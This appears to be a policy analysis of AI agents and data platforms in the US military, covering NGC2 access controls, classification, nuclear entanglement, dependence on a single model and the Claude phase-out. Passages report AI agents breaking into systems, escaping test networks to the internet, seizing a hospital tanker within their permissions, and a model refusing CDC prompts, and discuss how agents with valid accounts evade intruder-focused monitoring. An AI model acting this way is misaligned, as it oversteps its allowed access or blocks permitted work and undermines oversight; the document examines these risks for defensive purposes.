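The Medicare case is a poor guide to how often a Pentagon agent would break into a system. Unlike the open internet, a military network has restrictions that would have stopped the Medicare agent: outsiders can't normally reach it, every user has an identity, and an agent's account can be limited to certain systems. The agents that caused trouble for OpenAI were also mostly in internal tests, with fewer safeguards than the products it sells.

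However, networks are sometimes less closed than their owners believe. AAP reported that a mistake in a testing company's set-up let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet when they should not have been able to, and that Anthropic had disclosed a similar mistake the week before. An agent on a closed network is also already past the network's outer defenses, and may find old software there whose designers assumed that anyone who could reach it was trustworthy. The target database in the Minab case is about 40 years old.

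The risks that don't involve a break-in carry over more directly. The agent that took the hospital's tanker used only its own permissions, and the four agents that misread the bridge used only shared records, so better access controls would not have prevented either mistake. Both could be more likely in a headquarters than in an ordinary office, because conditions change by the hour and people share much of what they know in telephone calls that no database records. But a headquarters also has a duty officer, a clear chain of responsibility and long practice at asking for confirmation, and few of the experiments included anything similar.

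Noticing a problem may be harder on a classified network than on the internet, where independent researchers found much of the OpenAI agents' activity by reading public pages. People outside the armed forces can't read a classified network, and the armed forces can't check all the activity by hand. At one minute per session, reading the 180,000 weekly sessions that GenAI.mil recorded in April would take about 75 people working full time, and those sessions were for office tasks. Most monitoring would have to be automatic, and it would have to look for unusual results as well as intruders, because an agent with a valid account doesn't look like an intruder.

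Published counts of incidents are little help in estimating how often they happen. METR found 24 in public documents, and 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models. That probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its agents behave. A military that had the same incidents would have published none of them. Agent Network is also less than six months old, so the lack of known cases from it is only slightly reassuring.

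The Pentagon's public safeguards mostly concern information security. An official told Breaking Defense that the authorisation for GenAI.mil's agents showed that they met strict security controls for handling information. That is evidence that an agent will keep a document on the right network, but not that it will understand the document or act on it appropriately. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief of the Pentagon's AI office, described himself as "on team 'Go Fast'", but also credited a team that tests whether tasks involving AI are safe and reliable.

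A shortage of computing power may limit agents somewhat in the meantime. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because the department lacks the capacity to run it, and that he wanted models no larger than each job required. With less computing power, agents would also be less able to make the long, persistent attempts that went wrong in OpenAI's tests.

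The civilian evidence shows that all of these failures can happen, but it is too far removed from military work to show how often they would. They matter little for GenAI.mil's office assistants while a person still reads each draft and passes it on. For Agent Network, if the Pentagon's description of it is complete, the likelier harm at present is a misleading set of options, which an officer still has to read. That would change if its agents gained permission to alter the systems they scan, because a mistaken change may reach the next agent before an officer sees it.

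## Which protective boundaries does the new connection cross?

Restricting an agent's account only helps if the platform tracks who may see and change what. Separate systems restricted much of this access without extra software, because an officer with no account on the intelligence network couldn't read its data. Once a platform connects the systems, software has to enforce the limits that their separation used to enforce. These limits include security clearances, the legal line between military and intelligence work, the rules on what allies may see, and the separation of conventional forces from nuclear ones.

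### Who can see what in NGC2

The most detailed public evidence about clearances comes from NGC2. The Army hopes to give the system to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its design as having four layers, each under its own programme manager.

| Layer | What it provides | Requested for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The tools that soldiers see and use | $215 million |
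| Data | A common source that applications read from and publish to | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Computing and storage, with or without a cloud connection | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Radios and satellite links that move the data | $1,742 million |

In a stovepiped system, one contractor often supplied all four. In NGC2, a new artillery program can use every source already in the data layer, and other programs can use its results. By August 2026, the version built around Anduril's software had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Lockheed Martin is building a second version for another division. Because programs share data this way, the platform now has to check, for every user and every record, whether that user should have access to that record.

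To read a secret document, a soldier normally needs both a clearance at that level and a job-related reason, which the military calls "need to know". An early prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system enforced neither requirement. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that any authorised user could reach all applications and data. The system also kept no log of what users did. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

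Chiulli also complained about applications from outside companies, some of which were running without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 possible flaws, but reviewers had not yet assessed them, and automatic scans often flag harmless code. The memo concluded that an enemy could plausibly gain lasting access unnoticed, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

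Weaknesses in individual applications do more damage when the applications are connected. Suppose that 40 applications hold equal amounts of data and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an intruder in during a year. The chance of at least one break-in is 33 per cent. Each break-in exposes a fortieth of the data if the applications are separate, but all of it if every application can reach everything. Connecting them therefore raises the expected loss from 1 per cent of the data to 33 per cent, even though no application has become less secure.

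Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, a partner in the project, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about who could see what in the combined system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and "put mitigations in place", according to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025). The headline goes further than Garciga did, because a mitigation may reduce a risk without removing it.

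The system was a prototype, and the Army's own staff found the faults within months of the contract award. But the memo also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", and Anduril had boasted of having a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract. Developers in a hurry can easily put off access rules, because a demonstration works just as well without them.

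Army officials told Axios that by August 2026 every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the operational environment. Scanning continues while the software is in use. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The Army's cyber command also assessed the platform's defences over the preceding year. These measures address the complaint about unsafe software fairly well, and the monitoring suggests the Army can now see more of what happens on the platform. Officials said much less about whether users now see only what their clearance and job allow. They also said security had shaped the platform from the beginning and had determined which vendors could join, which is hard to reconcile with the memo.

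A language model can also reveal restricted information without quoting it. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance asks which roads are safe, and the model's account can read top-secret reports. The model might use one of those reports to answer "avoid the coast road", and the officer would have learned something from a report they may not read. Instructing the model to keep secrets is a weak protection, because it relies on the model to judge what each sentence gives away. It is safer for the database to check the officer's clearance at every tool call, so that restricted records never reach the model. A useful log would include the question, the tool calls and the records returned, since the question alone doesn't show what the officer found out.

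### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Checking records one at a time misses secrets that no single record contains. In an invented example, an enemy knows that a division will cross a river at one of 24 places. An unclassified fuel schedule fits eight of them, a list of road repairs fits six, and a request for spare bridge parts fits five. Only one place fits all three documents. Any supply clerk might properly see all three, but together they reveal where the division will cross.

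Officials can classify a collection of facts more highly than its parts, but only if someone notices what the facts reveal together. A store of 1,000 records contains about 166 million sets of three, too many for people to check one by one. Separate systems gave some protection because related facts, such as fuel schedules and road repairs, were kept in different places. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, describes removing that separation as the aim. He says the Army will move its scattered data into one protected place, aggregate it and apply AI to it. The result would be useful to spies as well as to legitimate planners.

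A model's answers also need a classification. A document usually gets the highest marking of anything in it. Under that rule, the model's answer about the river crossing is unclassified, because all three sources were. The rule can also set the marking too high. If the model reads 39 unclassified reports and one top-secret report to find the nearest fuel depot, its answer is marked top secret, and the tanker driver can't see it.

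The Pentagon now plans to have AI help with classification itself. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial within six months, using an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. These are the initial decisions that a kind of information needs protection, and specially designated officials have always made them. Everyone who later marks a document on the subject has to follow them.

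There is a good case for trying it. According to Feinberg's memo, outdated procedures cause wrong classifications that keep data in isolated systems. GAO's auditors reached a similar conclusion in 2025. An Air Force notice from August describes hundreds of officials using old software, with high error rates and frequent over-classification. It also describes a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At a minute a page, reading them all would take about 1,170 people working full time for a year.

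But at that volume, even rare mistakes add up. If software wrongly lowered the classification of one page in 10,000, it would expose 14,000 pages. A mistake in an original decision would also spread to every document that relies on it. The Pentagon didn't immediately say which AI models it would use. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce misclassification and that most information is probably not very sensitive. But he also warned that AI could make mistakes faster, and that quicker declassification could let an adversary piece together a secret from separate releases. The trial could test for that second risk by giving a separate model everything already released, adding the next batch, and checking what it can infer. Human reviewers could never check 140 million pages this way, though an enemy could use the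 same method on any pages that become public.

Department of War leaders are also pushing for data sharing. The department's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) authorised its AI office to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who refuses the office's request has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive non-statutory requirements. These measures address GAO's earlier finding that nobody was responsible for removing obstacles to sharing. They also reverse the burden of proof, because officials must now justify refusing a release but not agreeing to one, even a careless one. The strategy's stated reason is that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

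### Military and intelligence authority

The board can't waive an Act of Congress, and the line between military operations and intelligence work rests on two parts of the US Code. Title 10 provides much of the legal framework for the armed forces. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that Title 50 does the same for the intelligence agencies, including the CIA and its covert actions.

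The line mainly protects Congress's ability to find out what the government is doing in secret. Until the mid-1970s, Congress paid little attention to intelligence work. Then newspapers revealed that the CIA had run covert programmes in Southeast Asia and watched anti-war activists at home, and Congress began writing rules. A covert action, meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, now needs a written finding by the president, and the intelligence committees should generally hear of it in advance. The Pentagon generally tells the armed services committees about secret military operations under Title 10 after the operations have begun, often while briefing them on a larger campaign.

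Similar operations can therefore fall under different rules. After the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, CIA director Leon Panetta called it a Title 50 covert operation that the president had commanded through him. But according to *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* (Wall, 2011), Panetta also said that "the real commander" was Vice Admiral William McRaven, who led the military's special operations command.

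The line also runs through the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that analyses satellite images. The defence secretary has authority under both titles. Military operations have long included intelligence work that directly supports them, so a targeting officer who reads an intercepted message on Maven isn't necessarily crossing a legal boundary. DeVine reports that some lawyers describe the two titles as mutually supporting for this reason.

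Two projects aim to join much more of the data. According to the Department of War, Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence, meaning what analysts learn about foreign equipment, into weapons within hours instead of years. Project Grant is meant, in the vague words of the January strategy, to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure". Neither description mentions the law, but Stanley told Congress in May that both projects work by breaking down barriers between Title 10 and Title 50 data. Stanley also said that the Indo-Pacific Command helps lead Project Grant.

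He didn't specify the barriers, and the word could cover very different things. If the barrier is an incompatible file format, an adapter removes it without weakening any protection. If it is a separate network, the connection needs the access checks that NGC2's prototype lacked. If it is a legal limit on how an agency may use what it collects, only Congress can remove it, though a court can rule that it doesn't apply.

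Once an intelligence team works out how a captured missile finds its target, the connection could let programmers change the settings of a ship's jammer within a day. The risk is that conditions attached to the data get lost. Suppose an agency intercepts a call between two foreigners who mention an American, and the agency's rules require staff to hide the American's name except in certain cases. If a language model summarizes the call without marking the restriction, the next reader won't know it applied. The provenance record that guards against double counting could carry these conditions too.

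Bills in Congress address part of this. One from Senator Elissa Slotkin would prohibit the department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the defence policy bill a Senate committee drafted in June is less specific on this than other Democratic proposals.

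Oversight may suffer more than privacy. DeVine points out that combining intelligence and military work after 2001 made operations more efficient but harder to assign to the right committee for examination. Joining data could create more such cases. The strike on the school in Minab apparently began with an entry in an intelligence agency's database and ended with a military missile, and a committee that looked at only one half would miss how the error led to the strike. A good log of the whole chain would help both committees if both can read it. No public information shows what data the two projects have moved so far or whether anyone has misused it.

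### What allies may see

Sharing with allies usually depends on a disclosure officer, who decides what a particular country may receive. The officer has to find the relevant policy, remove anything that country may not see, and record the decision. Maven's disclosure tool uses a language model to find the policy, which is sensible, since the policies are long and the officer can check a quoted paragraph against the original. Removing the right details is harder, because a summary could leave out a satellite's name but keep the exact minute it detected a convoy, and an expert could use that time to work out which satellite was overhead.

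Combining several countries' data creates a different problem, because the result can reveal something about each contributor. Suppose Australia and Japan each share radar data with the United States but not with each other, as in GAO's 2025 example, and both are tracking the same ship. If the American platform fuses the two tracks, it gets the best estimate but may not be able to give it to either ally. If it gives Australia the fused track anyway, and continues after the ship is out of range of every Australian and American radar, the Australians can learn the range of Japan's radar. Keeping a separate picture for each ally avoids this, but the three navies' displays may then show the same ship in three slightly different places, and the navies may even count it as more than one ship when they compare reports by radio.

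NATO's own version of Maven removes much of the technical difficulty, because NATO and the United States can describe a ship or a depot as the same type of object. Disclosure rules then become the main obstacle. There seems to be no public information on how data pass between NATO's copy and the American one, or on how often the disclosure tool makes mistakes. The Norfolk deputy commander told Janes about being careful with what goes in and comes out, which suggests that NATO is still working this out.

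Supporting Ukraine has given allies more practice at sharing data. Stanley describes the Sky Blue Environment, which the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate military aid and training. It hosts the War Data Platform, Maven's companion system. Project Koravai is a shared register of weapons, training and deliveries for Ukraine. Sky Blue and Koravai were each built for a purpose that all the partners had agreed on, which makes it easier to decide what belongs in them than in a general-purpose platform. NGC2 also exchanged data with multinational partners in a test early in 2026, according to GAO.

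Each partner that receives data must also protect it. Wallin raised the possibility that an adversary who failed to get information from American systems could get it through an ally with weak security. If ten partners each had a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one such breach would be 18 per cent. The usual answer is to send each ally only what it needs, but this limits the shared picture that makes the alliance's platform worth having.

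### Where conventional and nuclear forces overlap

Some of the equipment that warns of an attack and carries messages serves both conventional and nuclear forces. No public evidence indicates that a language model controls nuclear weapons or that Maven can transmit a launch order.

Early-warning satellites are the clearest example of a system that serves both nuclear and non-nuclear missions. Until the mid-1980s, the United States used them only to detect launches of nuclear-armed missiles, but they now support several non-nuclear missions, according to a study by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. Some communication systems carry both nuclear and non-nuclear traffic. A large radar at Fylingdales in England warns of nuclear attack and could also help defend against conventional ballistic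 missiles.

Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls the result "entanglement" and argues that it could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one by accident. If China disabled an American satellite because the satellite was helping to defend ships against conventional missiles, the United States would also lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack, and couldn't be sure why China did it. In an abstract, Acton (2018) names three ways this could lead to escalation. In a "misinterpreted warning", the Americans take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. In "crisis instability", a country fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them. In the "damage-limitation window", a country believes that it must act soon, while it can still see well enough to limit the harm from a nuclear attack.

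Acton thinks the danger is growing because non-nuclear weapons are getting better at reaching these systems, more of the systems have two roles, and the United States has cut back on spares since the Cold War to save money. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) also consider early-warning radars and satellites vulnerable to precision weapons, anti-satellite weapons and perhaps cyber attack. The argument is based on capabilities and military doctrine, because the United States, Russia and China have never fought the kind of war it describes. It also predates Maven's spread and does not discuss language models.

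A shared platform could still raise or lower the risk. If ordinary targeting came to depend on data from warning satellites, an enemy would have one more reason to attack those satellites. A hacker looking for convoy routes might also enter a network that carries nuclear warnings, and the defenders might misread the hacker's purpose. But Maven draws on many commercial and military sources, so an enemy gains less by destroying any one of them. Which effect is larger depends on which sources the platform uses, and the Pentagon is unlikely to publish that.

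The same concern applies to the targets an American platform recommends. In the war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, US forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. In a war with China, a similar list could include radars and command posts that also serve Chinese nuclear forces. Software that ranks targets by distance and available ammunition could not tell these apart from other targets unless someone had recorded their nuclear role. A joined system could be safer than separate ones here, because an analyst who knows about a radar's nuclear role could mark it in the common data model, and ordinary code could then block any strike on it until a senior officer approves. This would be one practical way to raise awareness within armed forces, which Acton considers the simplest first step.

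In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues for keeping nuclear control itself simple and separate. She credits the lack of any accidental nuclear detonation to conservative design. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb (isolation), the arming signal is unlike anything an accident would produce (incompatibility), and key components are made to fail safely in a fire (inoperability). Simple mechanical parts provide much of this protection. Leveson would minimise software in nuclear control and exclude AI altogether, because engineers can't yet give sufficient assurance that it will work as intended.

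Her examples show how parts that each work as designed can together cause an accident. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The aircraft's software was designed to choose a different missile if the selected one had a poor line of fire. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile. Nothing had broken, and the pilot had done what the test required.

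Leveson's case for isolation is strongest when applied to the weapon and the order to use it. It is harder to apply to warning, because a sensor has to share its data to be useful, and the warning network has relied on computers for decades. She acknowledges a few false alarms in that time, none of which led to a loss. Isolating systems also doesn't stop a leader from combining what different screens show. Stanley told Congress that Maven gives a single view to decision-makers from the front line up to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A president could receive a missile warning through the nuclear system, see the same satellite's detection on Maven a minute later, and take it as confirmation.

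Current law addresses AI in nuclear command only in broad terms. Section 1638 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2025 states a policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how the military validates command messages, and that the president's decision must still require positive human action, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Its title calls it a "sense of Congress", which usually expresses a view and doesn't create an enforceable ban. Encode, a campaign group that worked on the text, reads it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authority (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

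The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would go further and prohibit AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reports. Slotkin's bill has a similar ban. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. After the committee approved the draft in June, both chambers still had to pass it.

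A ban on AI in launch decisions is worth having, but it covers a step where few people want to use AI. It might not cover a language model that summarises warning reports for the president's advisers, although a misleading summary could influence the decision just as much. A narrower rule would help by requiring every missile warning on a shared display to name the sensor that produced it, and by never allowing a second copy from the same sensor to count as confirmation.

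## What fails together when many tools rely on one model?

Several tools that depend on one language model will be wrong together when the model is wrong, just as two displays that depend on one sensor will be. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Maven's users reach a language model through at least three tools, and until 2026 Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's decision to remove Claude that year is the best public evidence of the consequences of such dependence.

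### A thousand times more often

Suppose a headquarters has three tools. One warns of fuel shortages, another summarises enemy movements, and the third drafts messages to allies. Each is out of action on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, all three will be out on one day in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about once every 2,700 years.

Now suppose all three tools use the same language model, and a tenth of each tool's failures happen because the model is down. Each tool still fails on 1 per cent of days, but all three now fail together on about one day in a thousand, or once every 2.7 years.

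| Share of each tool's failures caused by the shared model | All three fail together |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 days |
| 1 per cent | About once in 10,000 days |
| 10 per cent | About once in 1,000 days |
| 50 per cent | About once in 200 days |

Testing each tool separately would not reveal the difference, because each has the same failure rate as before. Improving the tools separately would hardly help either. If engineers removed every fault outside the model, the three tools would still fail together one day in a thousand.

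A misreading shared by several tools is harder to notice than an outage. If an engineer reports that a bridge is "closed to tracks", meaning tanks and other tracked vehicles, a model might take this to mean railway tracks. The summary, the supply plan and the message to allies could then all treat the bridge as open to tanks, and an officer who compared them would find that they agreed.

### The dispute over Claude

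In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not consider Claude safe for either. The Pentagon denied wanting to do these things and objected to a supplier having a veto. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. In August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).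 A Pentagon official said the two cases concerned designations under different laws.

One worry relevant to common-cause failure is that a model might work out what a mission is for and stop working in the middle of it. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, calling this "a risk I cannot take". The court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The company can't see how the Pentagon uses the model, and its usage policy is only a contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

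A model can still refuse requests without outside interference. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix this. If a model behind several military tools did the same, all of them might refuse the same kind of request on the same day. This could happen with any company's model, which is a reason to test every model for refusals before deployment.

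### What had to be rebuilt, retested and relearned

A source close to Palantir says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Most of the work was in what people had built around the model. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A prompt is the written instruction that a model receives along with a question. Developers adjust the wording until one model gives the answers they want, and another model may respond differently to the same words.

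An ordinary program that Claude wrote can keep running without Claude, which is another reason to have a model write adapters instead of translating messages live. If the model disappears, engineers lose a quick way to make new adapters, but the existing ones still work.

Sources told Defense One that operators would also need to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies that used Claude, and check that the replacements worked as expected. Checking takes time. In the question about fuel near a bridge, if the old model treats "near" as within 5 kilometres and the new one as within 10, officers will get a longer list of battalions although nothing on the ground has changed. Testers can find such differences by putting saved questions to both models, but someone then has to decide which answer is right. It takes about 300 correct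 answers in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent.

A replacement system would also need security approval. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report. An official said staff were meanwhile using Excel to do by hand some of the searches of large datasets that Claude had done. Developers expected to lose agents they had built to sift data. Some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and several plainly preferred Claude, so they may have emphasized the disadvantages of switching.

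Users also had to learn a new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that people would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Suppose the old model made ten mistakes in every thousand summaries and experienced officers caught eight of them. The new model makes half as many, but the officers catch only one of the five because the mistakes are unfamiliar. Four mistakes now get through instead of two.

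Kahn described Claude as working more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent, with no connection to effectors, so removing it left the radar feeds, the adapters and the map in place. Press accounts of the change describe lost time and frustration, but no failed operation.

### How long did it take?

Early on, Defense One's sources thought it could take anywhere from three months to twelve or more for the military to have such a powerful model on its classified networks again. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley expected it to take over a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran. Three days later, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, a Marine colonel said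 his service would not be using Claude in Maven at all.

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave all units 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI from military systems. The Defense Post's *Pentagon Memo Sets 180-Day Countdown to Pull Anthropic AI From Military Systems* reports that the order covered nuclear command, missile defence and cyber operations, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's model, Claude, was running in all of them.

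On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, including all of the Maven work "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reports. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean news article, relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The article says the work was due to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because Claude was in several systems. The dates given suggest a delay closer to five weeks.

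Both accounts put the end of the work around the start of October, roughly seven months after Trump's order, but it is harder to tell when the work on Maven itself ended. The Korean article mentions Maven as a system that had used Claude, but does not name the systems that caused the delay. "Transitioned" could also mean that a new model was answering most questions in Maven while a few old workflows still called Claude. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in describing a smooth change. His 90 per cent could refer to systems, users or workload, and the last tenth may have been the hardest. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing the date each system last sent Claude a request.

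Whether the new models do the job better is also uncertain. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither person offered a measurement, and both could be right, because the models had six months to improve.

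Seven months is a long time to replace a model that took minutes to swap, especially since the Pentagon chose the date and could keep using the old model while it prepared the new ones. Sources told Reuters that Claude remained in use after the blacklisting, including for the war with Iran. The phase-out allowed this, and commanders may not have wanted to change tools in the middle of a war. If a technical fault or a missile strike had taken the model offline, they could not have kept using it during the transition.

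### Do several models solve the problem?

Michael said the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they might depend on one provider (Fortune, 2026). The dependence had grown partly out of convenience. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. By September, Michael was calling reliance on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any model might fall behind its competitors.

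By then the Pentagon had already signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its secret and top-secret networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. When the agreements were announced, it was unclear how many already had permission to operate on those networks. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, so the agreements may cover fewer than eight separate models. Kahn welcomed the change partly because users who can compare several models' answers may learn sooner where each is weak.

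A second model is a good remedy for outages and contract disputes if it is ready to use. If each of two models is down 1 per cent of the time, independently, both will be down 0.01 per cent of the time. But the second model has to work with the prompts and workflows already in place. With 50 workflows and three models, testers have 150 combinations to check, and have to check again when a company releases a new version. A headquarters might sensibly keep a tested spare for the ten workflows it can't do without, and accept a delay for the rest.

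Using several models is a weaker remedy for mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a test of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random choice would produce agreement a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

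Suppose two models each misread 4 per cent of reports. If their errors were independent, both would misread 0.16 per cent of reports. If the second model also misreads half of the reports that the first misreads, both will misread 2 per cent. If they give the same wrong reading in 60 per cent of those cases, an officer who compares their answers will miss mistakes in 1.2 per cent of reports. That is a large improvement on 4 per cent, and it may well justify running a second model on the reports that matter most. But an officer who assumed the models were independent would put far too much trust in their agreement.

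The 60 per cent figure comes from multiple-choice questions, and models could agree more or less often on military reports. Today's models are much more accurate than most of those in the two studies, which reduces the number of shared mistakes but doesn't make the remaining mistakes independent. The Pentagon could measure the overlap by giving the same set of its own reports to each supplier's model and recording which reports several models misread.

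Even models with nothing in common would read the same records, so an outdated entry like the one for the school in Minab would mislead them all. Stanley's statement to Congress describes the War Data Platform as a "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. One agreed record prevents tools from using three versions of a unit's position, but an error in that record can make every tool that reads it fail.

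The same applies to outages. If each of two independent models is down 1 per cent of the time and the shared data layer 0.1 per cent, users lose the service about 0.11 per cent of the time, and the data layer causes about nine-tenths of the loss. Adding a third model would hardly change this. The money would be better spent on a second copy of the data elsewhere, preferably where a faulty update can't reach both copies at once.

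### When the data centre or the link is gone

Models from different companies can also share a building, a power supply or a cable. In the first days of the war, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. He doesn't describe the damage or identify any military work at the centres. The strikes show that an enemy may regard computing as a target, and a single hit could take two models offline even if their suppliers have no other connection.

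The Pentagon plans to address this with computing at three levels. National centres of more than 100 megawatts would train the largest models, and regional centres of more than 10 megawatts would serve the combatant commands. The third level would be mobile units of up to 1 megawatt, which Stanley calls "data centers in a box", meant to keep working with no outside connection. Some would travel by truck or ship, and the smallest would fit in a backpack. Stanley told Congress in May that his office was already installing smaller "edge nodes", linked to Maven, with units in the Middle East, and that four more were on the way.

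A unit with its own node could still analyse video from its own drones, translate captured documents and search the orders it had already received after losing its connection. But its picture of everyone else would start to go out of date at once. After six hours, a neighbouring battalion could be 30 kilometres from its symbol on the map.

Reconnection can also create conflicting records. Suppose two battalions lose contact with headquarters and each reserves the same tanker on its local copy of the transport database. When the link returns, the platform has two valid reservations for one tanker. If it keeps the later one, the other battalion may already have planned its move around fuel that won't arrive. Designers can reduce such conflicts by giving each battalion a fixed share of the tankers to use while disconnected, though some tankers may then stand idle while another unit runs short.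 For anything scarce, it is safer to have an officer settle the conflict than to leave it to the software.

Staff working by hand are the last backup when the platform fails, and a successful platform may leave fewer of them. The staff who returned to Excel in March could do so because they still knew where the data was and how to search it. If a targeting cell of 20 people with Maven does the work of 2,000, those 20 could do only about a hundredth of it by the old methods when Maven is down. A commander who wants to keep fighting through an outage has to decide in advance which tasks matter most, and have the staff practise them with the platform switched off.

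## Can unplanned interactions be found before they do harm?

An unplanned interaction is harder for a headquarters to practise for than an outage, because nobody has described it yet. Testers can still look for such interactions by trying combinations of conditions or working through the design on paper, and they can watch for them once people are using the system.

### Eight runs instead of a million

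Testing each part separately isn't enough, because every part may pass and the whole system may still fail. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999 even though its legs and its software both worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they gave off a brief false signal, as expected. The software's engineers had been told that any such signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early.

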